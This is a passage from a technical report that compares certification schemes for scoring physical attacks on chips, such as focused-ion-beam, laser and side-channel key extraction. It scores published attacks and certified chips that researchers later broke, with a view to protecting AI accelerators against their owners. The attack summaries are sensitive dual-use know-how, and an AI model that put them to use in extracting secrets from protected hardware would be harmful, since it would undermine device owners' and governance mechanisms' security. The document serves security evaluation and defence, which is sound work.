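The estimate assumes one expert, a bespoke microscope, public information and fewer than ten chips. Time is the most uncertain factor. Identification scores 12 to 15 points if it takes anywhere from a few days to more than a month, and exploitation scores 13 or 14 if it takes between a few hours and a few days. The total is 25 to 29 points. That whole range is rated Moderate, so the uncertainty about time doesn't change the rating.

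In *Key Extraction Using Thermal Laser Stimulation* (2018), Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues attacked a newer Xilinx FPGA, the 20-nanometre Kintex Ultrascale. The chip has a counter that limits how often anyone can restart it, and they considered optical probing infeasible against that defence because probing needs many measurements. Thermal laser stimulation, in which a laser slightly heats parts of a chip, needs only one measurement. They used it to read the 256-bit key from a small memory that a battery powers when the FPGA is off. In tests with seven different keys, their software recovered every bit.

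Developing the attack took about seven hours of measurements, and each further key took less than 15 minutes. Renting the complete setup with an operator costs 300 dollars an hour. Lohrke and colleagues therefore estimate the cost at 2,100 dollars for development and 75 dollars per key, or twice that if everything took twice as long.

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation | Reason for the range |
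|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1–2 | 0 | The seven hours don't include writing the software |
| Expertise | 5 | 2–4 | A proficient attacker might manage with the finished software |
| Knowledge and samples | 0 | 0 | – |
| Equipment | 3–5 | 4–6 | Cheaper equipment may be enough |
| Total | 9–12 | 6–10 | |

The points add up to 15 to 22, which ranges from no rating to Enhanced-Basic. Equipment accounts for much of the spread. A specialist laser microscope costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, which makes it Bespoke, but Lohrke and colleagues expected that an attacker could buy or build a slower system for tens of thousands. Krachenfels, Lohrke and colleagues later evaluated cheaper equipment for the same purpose in *Evaluation of Low-Cost Thermal Laser Stimulation for Data Extraction and Key Readout* (2020). Even with the expensive microscope, the total stays below 25, so this attack also falls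 short of the Moderate rating expected for bespoke tools.

The score is low for such a modern chip because the FPGA is switched off during the attack, so its active defences can't respond. The key memory also has unusually large cells, about 2.8 by 3.1 micrometres, whereas the researchers had expected roughly 0.3 by 0.3 for 20-nanometre technology. They think designers chose large cells for reliability and battery life. The researchers expect the attack to work down to the 5-nanometre generation with a better lens if later chips keep the same proportions, though they warn that newer transistor types may respond differently to heat. So a newer manufacturing process doesn't by itself raise a chip's score.

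A fairly simple defence might prevent this attack. Lohrke and colleagues added a noisy current to the battery supply, and at the strongest setting they could no longer make out the memory in the image. They calculated that the battery would still last eleven years, not counting what the noise source would consume. Xilinx already offered another protection, which encrypts the stored key with a key common to all Ultrascale devices. An attacker who reads the memory then gets only the encrypted key and can't inspect or change the design. They could still clone the design, because any other Ultrascale chip holds the common key and can decrypt the copied key.

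### Reading the memory cells directly

Among invasive attacks since the start of 2025, the one on Raspberry Pi's RP2350 microcontroller is unusually well documented, because the manufacturer had invited people to break the chip. The RP2350 keeps its boot keys in antifuses, memory cells that the manufacturer or customer can program only once. Chip companies had long sold antifuses as high-security memory. *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025) showed that the cells can be read with a FIB, and concluded that the companies' claim was untrue. The result matters for other chips too, because the memory is a standard block from the design company Synopsys that the paper describes as widely used.

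*RP2350 Hacking Challenge* (2025), by the security firm IOActive, estimates that an attacker with the right equipment could extract data stored on the chip "in a matter of days". A focused ion beam (FIB) system costs several hundred thousand dollars, plus tens of thousands a year to run, but attackers can rent time on one.

If "days" means less than a week, exploitation scores 14 points: 4 for time, 4 for an expert and 6 for the FIB. Identification scores 12 to 16: 5 for expertise, 5 for equipment, 2 to 5 for time and perhaps 1 for samples. The total is 26 to 30, a Moderate rating. In its simple form, the attack doesn't separate two neighbouring rows of memory, so a recovered bit is 1 if either row holds a 1 (IOActive, 2025). If both rows held secret data, a laboratory would have to add the effort of telling them apart.

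The FIB attack would not affect the RP2350's certificate, because easier attacks would already keep the chip below a Moderate rating. The paper *Security through Transparency* describes five attacks that defeat the chip's secure boot with voltage changes, electromagnetic pulses or lasers. One successful entrant, quoted in Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency RP2350 Hacking Challenge results are in*, called the challenge "a multi-month project". Suppose an expert needs more than a month and Specialized equipment to find such an attack, and a proficient attacker can repeat it within a day. The attack then scores 13 for finding it plus 9 for repeating it, a total of 22, or 18 with Standard equipment.

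A case from August 2026 shows that reading a chip's memory directly can take as few as three chips. Skorobogatov and Vertal (2026), in *World-First SEM-based Recovery of Crash EDR Data from the EEPROM*, recovered the crash record from the airbag controller of a Mercedes van after an electrical fault had burned holes in its chips. They practised on two blank memory chips of the same model, then used an electron microscope to read all the data from the damaged one. It was an ordinary 16-kilobyte chip with no defences against an attacker, so a total score would mean little. However, using only three chips adds no points for samples, and the damaged chip no longer worked when it was read, so defences that depend on a running chip would have made no difference.

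### Rented machines and the cost of each further chip

The last column of this table gives the total for the case in which all chips of a type share the extracted secret.

| Attack | Identification | Exploitation | Total | Total for a shared secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented FIB attack | 15 | 14 | 29 | 15 |
| Infineon chip, Tarnovsky | 15–23 | 13 | 28–36 | 15–23 |
| Kintex 7, Tajik and colleagues | 12–15 | 13–14 | 25–29 | 12–15 |
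| Kintex Ultrascale, Lohrke and colleagues | 9–12 | 6–10 | 15–22 | 9–12 |
| RP2350 antifuses, Zonenberg and colleagues | 12–16 | 14 | 26–30 | 12–16 |

Only the attack on the Infineon chip has a realistic chance of reaching 31 points. The FIB attacks still all have similar scores, even though one chip had a mesh and light sensors and the other was a general-purpose microcontroller. The expert and the bespoke tool alone account for at least 20 points in each attack.

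Some of those points are in doubt because an attacker can rent a FIB. If a laboratory rated a rented FIB as Specialized, the invented attack's score would drop to 25 and the antifuse attack's to between 22 and 26. The points for expertise would normally remain, because the attacker would still need the skill to use the machine.

The points rank the attacks on the Infineon chip and the Ultrascale in the same order as their costs, which were 200,000 dollars and a few thousand dollars respectively. They are a poor guide to the cost of attacking a whole fleet, because the exploitation points cover only one further chip. At 15 minutes and 75 dollars each, a thousand Ultrascale keys would take 250 hours and cost 75,000 dollars. At six or seven hours each, a thousand Infineon chips would occupy one machine day and night for 250 to 290 days, and would cost 2.1 to 2.45 million dollars if every hour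 cost 350 dollars. That difference would matter a great deal to the owner of a large cluster, but it is worth only 3 points in the time factor.

### The working group's own examples

The JIL hardware-attacks subgroup published a few example calculations to help laboratories score attacks consistently. Schröder presented them on the subgroup's behalf in *Examples for the Calculation of Attack Potential for Smartcards*. The subgroup used theoretical designs to avoid exposing any manufacturer's product. The examples include reading a chip's internal lines with needles, disturbing the chip with light, and deducing a key from its power consumption.

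All three attacks share the same base score. Identification takes under a month (3) and needs an expert (5), some knowledge of the chip's commands (2) and Specialized equipment (3). Exploitation takes under a week (4) and needs a proficient attacker (2) with the same class of equipment (4). The attacks with needles and with light therefore each total 13 + 10 = 23. Power analysis leaves the chip undamaged but gets 4 more points for an open sample, which brings it to 27.

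These points fit the current table, with two exceptions. An open sample is no longer worth 4 points, so power analysis would now total 25 or 28, depending on how well the developer controls the samples. The light attack used a microscope and a photographic flash, which the group counted as Specialized. ENISA now lists flash lights as Standard, so the light attack's total would fall to 19 unless another step needed better tools. The rating levels also have new names. Schröder describes a chip with 23 points as resistant to "low" attack potential, which is now called Enhanced-Basic.

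The hypothetical FIB attack scores 6 points more than the group's needle attack. It gains 2 points for a longer search, 2 for needing an expert in exploitation and 4 for a better machine, but loses 2 because it needs no non-public information. The needle attack scores 23 points on a chip assumed to have no countermeasures, and Schröder names shields and more complicated wiring as ways to raise that score. It still scores higher than the 15 to 22 points estimated for the attack on the Ultrascale FPGA, which had several countermeasures, although none were effective against a laser when the power was off.

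Schröder adds that most published attacks on leftover factory test functions score near the border between no rating and the lowest rating. He also warns that the examples don't replace testing. To claim the 23 points for the needle attack, a laboratory has to show the signal from one internal line of the actual product and demonstrate that it could reach the other lines.

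## How do other schemes grade the same attack?

The hypothetical FIB attack that scores 29 points under the JIL smartcard method scores 20 under the general table in the CEM, and about 28 under the rules for payment terminals and similar boxes. Under all three, the chip would pass at AVA_VAN.4 and fail at AVA_VAN.5. But if the search took three or fifteen weeks instead of six, the chip would get different verdicts under the smartcard method and the CEM. The attack wouldn't be scored at all under PSA Certified, which leaves attacks this difficult out of scope, or under FIPS 140-3, which tests for protective features instead.

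### The general table

Laboratories use the CEM's table for products that have no rating rules of their own. Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022) gives these points:

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 2 for up to two weeks, 4 for up to a month; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for up to two, three, four, five and six months; 19 for anything longer |
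| Expertise | Layman 0, Proficient 3, Expert 6, Multiple Experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the TOE | Public 0, Restricted 3, Sensitive 7, Critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited 0, Easy 1, Moderate 4, Difficult 10, None: the attack is impossible |
| Equipment | Standard 0, Specialised 4, Bespoke 7, Multiple Bespoke 9 |

Under the CEM, the laboratory scores each factor once, covering both finding the attack and carrying it out. The time scale has finer steps than the smartcard method's, which gives five weeks and fifteen weeks the same score. In the CEM, each additional month up to the sixth adds two or three points.

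The window of opportunity replaces the count of samples. It combines how long the attacker needs access to the product with how many copies the attack uses up. Access is Easy if the attack takes less than a day and fewer than ten samples, and Moderate if it takes less than a month and fewer than a hundred. It is Difficult if the attack exceeds either of those last two limits. If guards on regular patrol would catch an intruder before the attack could finish, the window is None and the attack doesn't count. An attacker who runs no risk of detection and can easily get enough samples scores 0. The owner of a few thousand accelerators would therefore score 0, but someone who had to work unnoticed for a month in another company's machine room would score 10 for the same attack.

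Common Criteria describes the table as a guide and lets evaluators choose values between the printed ones. In its worked example, a layman guesses a short numeric code at a terminal in about 42 hours. This attack gets 1 point in total, although the table seems to give 2, one for time and one for easy access.

The bands have nearly the same names as in the smartcard method, but the names are one step apart:

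| CEM total | CEM band | Smartcard total | Smartcard band | Highest level the product can meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | 0–15 | No rating | None |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | 16–20 | Basic | AVA_VAN.2 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | 21–24 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 20–24 | High | 25–30 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 25 and above | Beyond High | 31 and above | High | AVA_VAN.5 |

The CEM's bands are based on the attacker who could carry out the attack, whereas the smartcard table's bands are based on the attacker whom the product resists. The CEM's "Beyond High" therefore covers the same attacks as the top smartcard band and is just as open-ended, so it isn't an extra grade. If an attack on a chip "rates High", the chip has failed AVA_VAN.5 under the CEM but passed it under the smartcard method, so a buyer has to ask which table the speaker means.

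### The FIB attack under both tables

Suppose that finding the invented attack takes six weeks and repeating it takes less than one. The CEM then gives 7 points for time, 6 for an expert and 7 for a bespoke tool, and none for public information or an owner's unlimited access. The total is 20, which is labelled High in the CEM. The same attack is labelled Moderate in the smartcard method, but the result is the same.

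Each of the other rows below changes one assumption. The columns headed "Level" give the highest AVA_VAN level that the chip could still meet.

| Change | Smartcard total | Level | CEM total | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 4 | 20 | 4 |
| Exploitation takes under a day | 28 | 4 | 20 | 4 |
| The search takes three weeks | 27 | 4 | 17 | 3 |
| The search takes fifteen weeks | 29 | 4 | 26 | 5 |
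| Both phases need experts in several fields | 33 | 5 | 22 | 4 |
| Identification needs Restricted information | 31 | 5 | 23 | 4 |
| Identification uses up 50 chips | 31 | 5 | 20 | 4 |
| A low-end FIB is enough | 25 | 4 | 17 | 3 |
| The secret is a class key | 15 | None | 20 | 4 |

The verdicts agree in only two of the nine rows. The CEM is stricter in most of the others, but it is more lenient when the only difficulty of an attack is the time it takes.

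It is also more generous to a chip with a class key, and here the smartcard method seems clearly better. The CEM has no separate exploitation points to drop, so a secret that would expose every chip of a type gets the same score as one that exposes a single chip. (The 15 points leave aside ENISA's conflicting rule on bespoke tools.)

The differences between schemes cause no dispute for a smartcard chip, because the smartcard rules apply. An accelerator isn't a smartcard, so whoever sets requirements for one would have to choose a rating table before anyone could interpret the points.

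### Boxes and boards

The closest precedent for protecting a whole board or server is the method for "hardware devices with security boxes". It covers payment terminals, tachographs (which record driving time in lorries) and hardware security modules (HSMs), which are computers that store keys and do cryptography inside a protective case. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023) takes its tables from a 2011 document on payment terminals. The European version, ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), has the same point values. It was a draft in February 2025, so the final text could differ.

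Both documents distinguish three physical scales. At the macroscopic scale, the attacker tries to get inside the device's enclosure. At the scale they call micro-technology, the attacker targets assembled parts, such as the data lines between chips on a circuit board. At the nano-technology scale, the target is the inside of a chip, as in a FIB attack. The scale affects the score through the tools, skill and time the attack requires, and has no points of its own.

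| Factor | Levels, from lowest to highest | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour, up to a day, up to a week, up to a month, longer | 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 | 0, 2, 3, 4, 7 |
| Expertise | Layman, Proficient, Expert, Multiple Expert | 0, 1, 2, 5 | 0, 1, 3, 6 |
| Knowledge of the TOE | Public, Restricted, Sensitive | 0, 2, 3 | 0, 2, 4 |
| Samples (times a factor for their number) | Non-functional, functional, fully operational | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2, 4 |
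| Equipment | None, Standard, Specialized, Bespoke, Multiple Bespoke | 0, 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 |
| Window of opportunity (if there is none, the attack is impossible) | Unlimited, Easy, Moderate, Difficult | 0, 1, 2, 4 | 0, 1, 3, 5 |

A product resists attackers of Basic potential from 14 points, Enhanced-Basic from 16, Moderate from 25 and High from 35.

The method measures time in working hours, with 40 to a week and 180 to a month. The laboratory divides the duration of an unattended measurement by three, because a computer, unlike a person, can work around the clock.

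An attack gets more points the closer its samples are to a device in real use. A non-functional sample lacks the final firmware and is used to study the mechanical design. A functional sample has the firmware but no valid keys, and a fully operational one could go straight into service. Using two samples of the same kind multiplies the points by 1.5, three or four by 2, five to ten by 4, and more than ten by 5.

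The invented FIB attack could score 28 points, which is Moderate, if it takes one fully operational device to find and another to repeat. Identification earns 5 points for time, 2 for an expert, 4 for the sample and 3 for equipment. Exploitation earns 3 for time, 3 for an expert, 4 for the sample and 4 for equipment. The equipment scores are for Specialized equipment, because ENISA lists all FIB systems as Specialized here. If the laboratory treated a high-end FIB as Bespoke instead, the total would be 32, still Moderate.

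The number of samples can change the rating much more easily. If the search used up five operational devices instead of one, the samples would earn 16 points instead of 4, and the total would rise from 28 to 40, well into the High band. Under the smartcard method, using five chips adds no points. ENISA requires a justification when an attack needs more samples than usual, and expects that finding most attacks on payment terminals will take one or two. But an owner with racks of identical machines could easily supply five samples, so the 12 extra points would overstate the protection.

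The laboratory scores all the steps of an attack together, as in the smartcard method, and opening the enclosure is just one of those steps. A case that an expert can open in an afternoon with ordinary tools therefore adds no points to the FIB attack, which already needs an expert, specialized equipment and more than a month.

A well-designed enclosure could add 10 points to the rating. If the attacker also had to mill through a case with a tamper-detecting mesh, a laboratory could reasonably count machining and microelectronics as separate fields of expertise, which adds 3 points in each of the two phases. Two clearly different specialized test benches count as Bespoke, which adds 2 points in each phase. The total would then be 38, or High. Under the smartcard method, a package can add at most 6 points.

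Many of the attacks ENISA describes are simple. Hot air loosens tamper-evident stickers, and a hairdryer softens the glue on a cover. An attacker can solder a switch's contacts together so that it can't detect an open lid, or cover a light sensor with black epoxy. Solvents dissolve the resin around a circuit board, but if the wire of an embedded mesh is chemically similar to the resin, the solvent also destroys the wire and may set off the alarm. A more extreme attack uses a precisely aimed shaped charge to disable the circuits before they erase the memory. Most of these attacks expose the circuit board and any unencrypted data on its tracks, so encrypting the traffic between chips can matter as much as strengthening the case.

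*CRA Standards Unlocked* (Loiseaux, 2026) presents a draft European standard under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act that would define security boxes more narrowly than their name suggests. A security box must contain several separate components inside an envelope that shows, resists or responds to tampering. A bare cryptographic chip doesn't qualify, and neither does an empty envelope or a case that only protects against the environment. An ordinary server in a steel chassis would therefore not qualify.

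The draft's test of physical resistance requires protection against all attacks that don't need specialist tools to probe the silicon directly. The required attack potential depends on the use. It is AVA_VAN.5 for devices that create legally recognised electronic signatures, and AVA_VAN.2 or 3 for less critical ones. A FIB attack does need such tools, so the first objective doesn't cover it, and a good enclosure rating may be weak evidence of how well the chip inside resists attack.

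Mao (2025), of the testing laboratory Applus+, suggests extending the method to the control units in cars, arguing that they face similar attacks to security boxes and that ENISA's model is mature enough for them. The method could also be extended to accelerator boards, although a board would need a tamper-protective envelope before there was much to assess.

### Lighter schemes for connected devices

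PSA Certified is an evaluation scheme for the roots of trust in connected devices such as sensors and household appliances. Laboratories work within a fixed time, and the scheme focuses mainly on software attacks that spread to many devices. In *PSA Certified Attack Methods* (2025), GlobalPlatform, the industry body that publishes the scheme's documents, adopts the points from a 2022 edition of the JIL smartcard method but leaves out the factor for open samples and some of the highest levels, such as Multiple Expert.

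| PSA Certified level | Attacks the device must resist | Lowest total a successful attack may have |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 0–15 points | 16 |
| Level 3 | 0–20 points | 21 |
| Level 4 | 0–24 points | 25 |

These thresholds match the boundaries of the smartcard bands. In points alone, Level 4 requires the same resistance as AVA_VAN.4, and no PSA level requires the 31 points of AVA_VAN.5. The 29-point FIB attack is out of scope at every level, so a device can hold a Level 4 certificate even if a laboratory knows the attack works. The attack scores 25 with a low-end FIB, one point above the Level 4 limit, and GlobalPlatform requires laboratories to test attacks that seem to lie just above a threshold. If the device held a class key and the laboratory dropped the exploitation points, as ENISA does, the attack would score 15 and be in scope even at Level 2.

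GlobalPlatform assumes that an attacker can run malicious code in the ordinary, less trusted part of the device, because it considers the software there too large and complex to keep attackers out. The laboratory therefore gives points only for the attack on the protected part. This assumption suits an owner who attacks his own accelerator, since he controls the software around the root of trust from the start.

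Most PSA certifications now follow SESIP, the Security Evaluation Standard for IoT Platforms. SESIP describes a device's security functions in different terms, but GlobalPlatform expects a device to withstand the same attacks under either scheme. There are separate SESIP profiles for PSA Levels 2, 3 and 4, so readers can't tell from "SESIP certified" alone how strong an attacker the device resists. Another European standard, *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (2022), has its own annex for calculating attack potential.

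People in the industry doubt that smartcard points suit all these products. O'Donoghue (2026) chairs the group that is preparing new guidance on attacks. In *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, he argues that evaluators apply the smartcard method where it was never meant to be used, because there are few established alternatives. Smartcards often share secret keys, and losing one is catastrophic. Many larger chips have a unique identity, so losing a key breaks only one device unless the attacker finds an easy way to get the others. Their makers also worry more about remote attacks than physical ones, and can patch their products regularly.

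He also objects that the method barely considers attacks with many parts. In his example, an attack on the protected software environment of a Qualcomm chip exploited four vulnerabilities in sequence, each of which earned only 6 to 8 points for identification. If a laboratory takes the highest level for each factor, the whole chain may score little more than one of its flaws, even though finding and combining all four is much harder.

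His objection about remote attacks matters less for governance mechanisms, because the owner has physical access to the chip. His objection about long attack chains still applies fully, since an owner could combine a software flaw with a physical attack.

### A separate minimum for repeating the attack

The smartcard method, the security-box method and PSA Certified all set thresholds only for the total score. A buyer could also require a minimum score for exploitation. If that minimum were 13 points, a chip whose lowest-scoring attack gets 20 for identification and 11 for exploitation would fail, although its total of 31 is enough for AVA_VAN.5. A chip with a class key would fail any such minimum if exploiting the key needs no second physical attack, however difficult the first extraction was. For someone who wants to protect a fleet of chips rather than a single one, an exploitation minimum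 would probably be more useful than requiring a higher total.

### Required features instead of scores

ISO/IEC (2022) distinguishes attack-based from specification-based evaluation in a technical report on the revised Common Criteria standards. The rating methods are attack-based. FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, is closer to specification-based. It prescribes protective features for each level and doesn't add up an attacker's time, skill and equipment, so it doesn't give a FIB attack a score.

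A buyer can learn from a FIPS certificate which kinds of protection a module has, but not how hard they are to defeat. A list of the Kintex Ultrascale's protections would have been the same before and after researchers read its key with a laser, but an attack-potential rating would have changed. However, a buyer who knows only that the easiest known attack scores 31 can't tell whether the product would erase its keys, leave visible damage or do nothing when someone opens it. Two laboratories should also find it easier to agree on whether a module erases its keys than on whether an attack scores 29 points or 31.

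The draft European standard for security boxes is meant to connect the two approaches. Loiseaux describes a mapping from FIPS 140-3 Level 3 and the payment industry's rules for HSMs to the assurance requirements of Common Criteria, so that a manufacturer can reuse existing evidence and supply what is missing. The mapping doesn't convert a FIPS level into points, and a laboratory still has to attack a product to show that it meets a given AVA_VAN level.

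## How far can a published rating be trusted?

A published AVA_VAN level is good evidence that a competent laboratory spent a few months attacking a chip and found no workable attack below the threshold, but much weaker evidence that no such attack exists. Researchers have broken several highly certified chips with attacks that would probably have scored far below the threshold for the claimed level. Outsiders can rarely check a score, and competent laboratories could reasonably disagree about many of the judgements behind it.

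### Three months of testing, then a discussion

ENISA's guideline for testing a new chip is about three person-months, but a laboratory may depart from it if it gives the certification body its reasons. For a composite product, such as an operating system on an already certified chip, ENISA expects one to three person-months, and the evaluator relies on the chip's earlier evaluation instead of repeating it. At 180 working hours a month, three person-months is 540 hours. A company that put five engineers on the same chip would match that in under three weeks.

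Laboratories get more out of this time by extrapolating from partial results and practising on open samples. To get an open sample, a laboratory has to describe the attack it plans and estimate the score with and without the sample. ENISA wants requests declined if they aren't for a specific attack. The rule saves money, but it probably also discourages the untargeted testing that sometimes reveals new flaws.

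A developer that disputes a score has a reason to argue that the attack is harder than the laboratory thinks. The chip's buyers take no part in the discussion, so the certification body has to resist scores that overstate the difficulty.

The developer also pays the laboratory. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, a large study of public certification documents, call this a conflict of interest that gives laboratories an incentive to pass products that should fail. Under the EUCC, however, a laboratory working at the "high" assurance level needs authorisation from a national authority as well as ordinary accreditation, as Andrukiewicz and Krawiec (2025) explain in *The Proactive Face of Cybersecurity*, drawing on their own laboratory's preparations. A reputation for lenient scoring would put that authorisation at risk.

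### What the public gets to see

Anyone can download the certificate, the certification report, the security target and any maintenance reports, which describe small changes to a product after certification. The tests, tools and detailed results usually stay confidential. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a full account of an attack that scored 32 points would save the next attacker most of the identification phase. But Janovsky and colleagues point out that it also means nobody can independently repeat the evaluation later. The same laboratory usually does the re-evaluations.

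Maintenance reports can be just as hard to check. Janovsky and colleagues examined 25 updates to products that had acquired a publicly known vulnerability since certification. One manufacturer had changed the manual to ensure that a vulnerable feature stayed switched off. Another update, three years after certification, fixed three flaws that had been public before the product was certified. Several updates dismissed vulnerabilities as outside the target of evaluation, but the reasoning was in a confidential impact analysis.

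Some of the most important limits on a rating are public but easy to miss. According to its certification report, one network camera was evaluated on the assumption that attackers could not connect a malicious device to the local network, so the laboratory probably never tested the network interface. The comparable assumption for an accelerator would be that the data centre operator is trustworthy, which would make the rating useless as evidence that the chip can resist attacks by its owner.

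### Certified chips that researchers later broke

The scores for the attacks below are estimates under the JIL smartcard method. No laboratory issued them.

The ROCA flaw, disclosed in 2017, came from a shortcut that Infineon's software library used to generate the prime numbers behind RSA keys. The shortcut left a pattern in the public keys that let an attacker calculate the private ones. Some affected products held certificates at EAL5 with additional requirements. Nemec, Sys and colleagues, who discovered the flaw, estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit key would take less than 100 years on one processor core in the worst case. The same computation would take about four days on 10,000 rented cores.

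The attacker never has to touch the chip. Suppose finding the flaw takes an expert over a month, and a proficient attacker can repeat the calculation within a week. ENISA counts hundreds of linked PCs as Specialized equipment, so identification scores 13 and exploitation 10. The total of 23 is Enhanced-Basic, two levels below AVA_VAN.5.

One flawed library can affect many certificates. Janovsky and colleagues linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found 119 more that referred to those 16. In a later study, *Chain of trust* (2024), Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues found that 77 certified products depended, directly or through other products, on a single Infineon chip with the flawed library.

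The public documents didn't help Estonia in time. In June 2017 an Austrian health provider's incident memo went to all EU members. It named two card products and their supplier but did not mention Infineon. Estonia's identity cards contained a different certified chip with the same library. According to Janovsky and colleagues, the Estonian government received the information only in early September, shortly before local elections in which people could vote with those cards.

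TPM-Fail (Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues, 2019) found that the time several TPMs took to produce a digital signature varied slightly with secret values. The researchers could work out the signing key by timing many signatures. One of the chips, made by STMicroelectronics, held both a FIPS 140-2 certificate and a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4 with additional requirements.

A timing attack needs only a computer that can request signatures from the chip. If an expert finds the leak in under a month and a proficient attacker repeats the attack within a day, both with Standard equipment, the score is 9 + 7 = 16, the lowest total that earns a rating. If finding the leak took more than a month, the score would be 18.

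**EUCLEAK (2024).** Thomas Roche of the security firm NinjaLab found a similar timing leak in another part of Infineon's cryptographic software, but he had to measure the chip's electromagnetic emissions to detect it. The affected chips include the one in the YubiKey 5, a small device people use to log in to their accounts. An attacker who extracts the device's key can make a working copy of it. Roche reported that the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels. His equipment cost roughly 10,000 euros, and he needed only a few minutes of measurements once the device was open.

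ENISA lists workstations for recording electromagnetic signals as Specialized. Identification would therefore score 13 if an expert needs more than a month, or 14 if more than four months. Exploitation within a day would score 9 to 11, depending on the skill required. The total is 22 to 25, again well short of 31. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) reports that the consultancy NCC Group was asked in late 2024 to duplicate the attack.

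### Why did the evaluations miss them?

For these three flaws, the public documents don't show whether the laboratory examined the relevant function and found nothing, or never examined it. The eighty evaluations that did not find EUCLEAK were probably not independent. Members of a product family often share components, and Janovsky and colleagues note that a developer can reuse part of one evaluation for the next. If the first laboratory accepted the library, later ones may have had little reason to examine it closely again.

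Another group of timing flaws, called Minerva, has a better documented cause. The affected smartcard, Athena IDProtect, used a separately certified library from the chipmaker Atmel. The library's security target described two sets of functions for elliptic-curve cryptography, one secure and one fast, and the fast set had no protection against power analysis. The card's developer seems to have used the fast set by mistake. If so, the card could leak its key even though the library worked as its security target described.

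*SoK* (2026), which draws on the writer's experience as an evaluator in an American laboratory, sorts evaluation failures into nine classes by the stage at which they occur. *Minerva* suggests that the handover from one evaluation to the next needs particular attention. An accelerator with a security block bought from a supplier would have the same weak point, because the company that certifies the block may not be the one that writes the firmware around it.

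Attackers can also benefit from the public documents. Before attacking Google's Titan security key, researchers looked for products that used the same cryptographic library and were easier to control. They found a smartcard from the same chipmaker, NXP, which ENISA would call a sibling product, and practised on that. After the attack worked on both the card and the key, they spent between half a day and a day searching certification documents for other products that might be vulnerable. Janovsky and colleagues repeated that search in 15 minutes with their own tool and found 15 more certificates that referred to the vulnerable library.

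### Do higher levels go with fewer known flaws?

Janovsky and colleagues tried to measure how often certified products fail by matching Common Criteria certificates to the US National Vulnerability Database. Of 1,631 active certificates, 88 had at least one known vulnerability, as did 274 of 3,725 archived ones. About 59 percent of the vulnerabilities became public after the product was certified.

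They then used rank correlation to compare the AVA_VAN level with the number and average severity of vulnerabilities that became public while the certificate was valid. A rank correlation of −1 means that higher levels always go with lower values, and 0 means that there is no such tendency.

| Requirement | Correlation with number of vulnerabilities | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
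| AVA_VAN level | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Evaluation assurance level (EAL) | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Scope of configuration management | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |

Products with a higher AVA_VAN level had almost as many known vulnerabilities as the rest, but the vulnerabilities tended to be less severe, which is mildly encouraging. However, severity correlates just as strongly with the requirements for configuration management, which cover how a developer keeps track of versions and documents. Careful developers may both make better products and apply for higher levels, in which case the laboratory's attacks might explain little of the difference.

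The study also left out smartcards, the products the rating method was made for. Smartcard makers rarely report flaws through the public database, which contained only two distinct smartcard flaws, affecting 23 certificates. The most common weaknesses in the rest of the data are software errors such as buffer overflows. A buyer therefore can't use the study's numbers to judge whether a chip at AVA_VAN.5 withstands a FIB attack any better than one at AVA_VAN.3.

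### Adding up judgements

The levels within each factor are in a sensible order. An expert is more capable than a proficient attacker, and a month is longer than a week. But the order doesn't show how much more effort each step represents, and adding up the points is valid only if they measure those differences.

Adding points is partly justified. In identification, going from an hour to a day, from a day to a week, or from a week to a month adds one point, and these steps multiply the time by 24, seven and about four. On a scale like this, adding points roughly corresponds to multiplying effort. That makes sense for time and expertise, because the cost of labour is the number of hours times the hourly rate. It makes less sense for a machine that the attacker buys, because its price is added to the cost of labour. A 300,000-euro tool gets 5 points in identification whether the work takes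 an afternoon or a year, although it is nearly the whole cost in the first case and perhaps half in the second.

The points also treat different kinds of effort as equivalent, which can be wrong for a particular attacker. In the identification phase, searching for more than a month instead of slightly less adds 2 points, and so does using up 50 chips instead of five. An owner of thousands of accelerators would hardly notice the extra chips.

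Small scoring disagreements can easily change a rating. Neighbouring levels in the smartcard table most often differ by two points. The Enhanced-Basic band runs from 21 to 24, so every total in it is within two points of another band. Moderate runs from 25 to 30, and a two-point change can move any total there except 27 and 28 into another band. A three-point change can move those as well.

### One fact, several scores

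The factors aren't independent either. ENISA expects expertise and equipment scores to be broadly consistent, because few people can use the most advanced tools well. Attackers often hire the operator along with the machine. A high-end FIB and its operator together add 20 points, so if a commercial service offers both at an hourly rate, most of the total becomes doubtful at once.

Andrukiewicz and Krawiec give a rare public example of a laboratory scoring its own attack. Their laboratory, at Poland's National Institute of Telecommunications, tested software that authorises electronic signatures on a server. In one test, the evaluators substituted a fake for the component that normally sends requests. They had to show that their tests were demanding enough for AVA_VAN.5, and used a set of factors from CSPN, a scheme for software products.

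| Factor | Level chosen | Points | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Over a month | 7 | Two types of software to study, and extensive automated testing with malformed input |
| Expertise | Multiple experts | 8 | The attack required complex software |
| Knowledge | Critical | 11 | The evaluators reviewed the source code |
| Access | Easy | 1 | An ordinary user account was enough |
| Equipment | Specialized software | 2 | Same as for expertise |
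| Total | | 29 | Above 25, so "Very High" |

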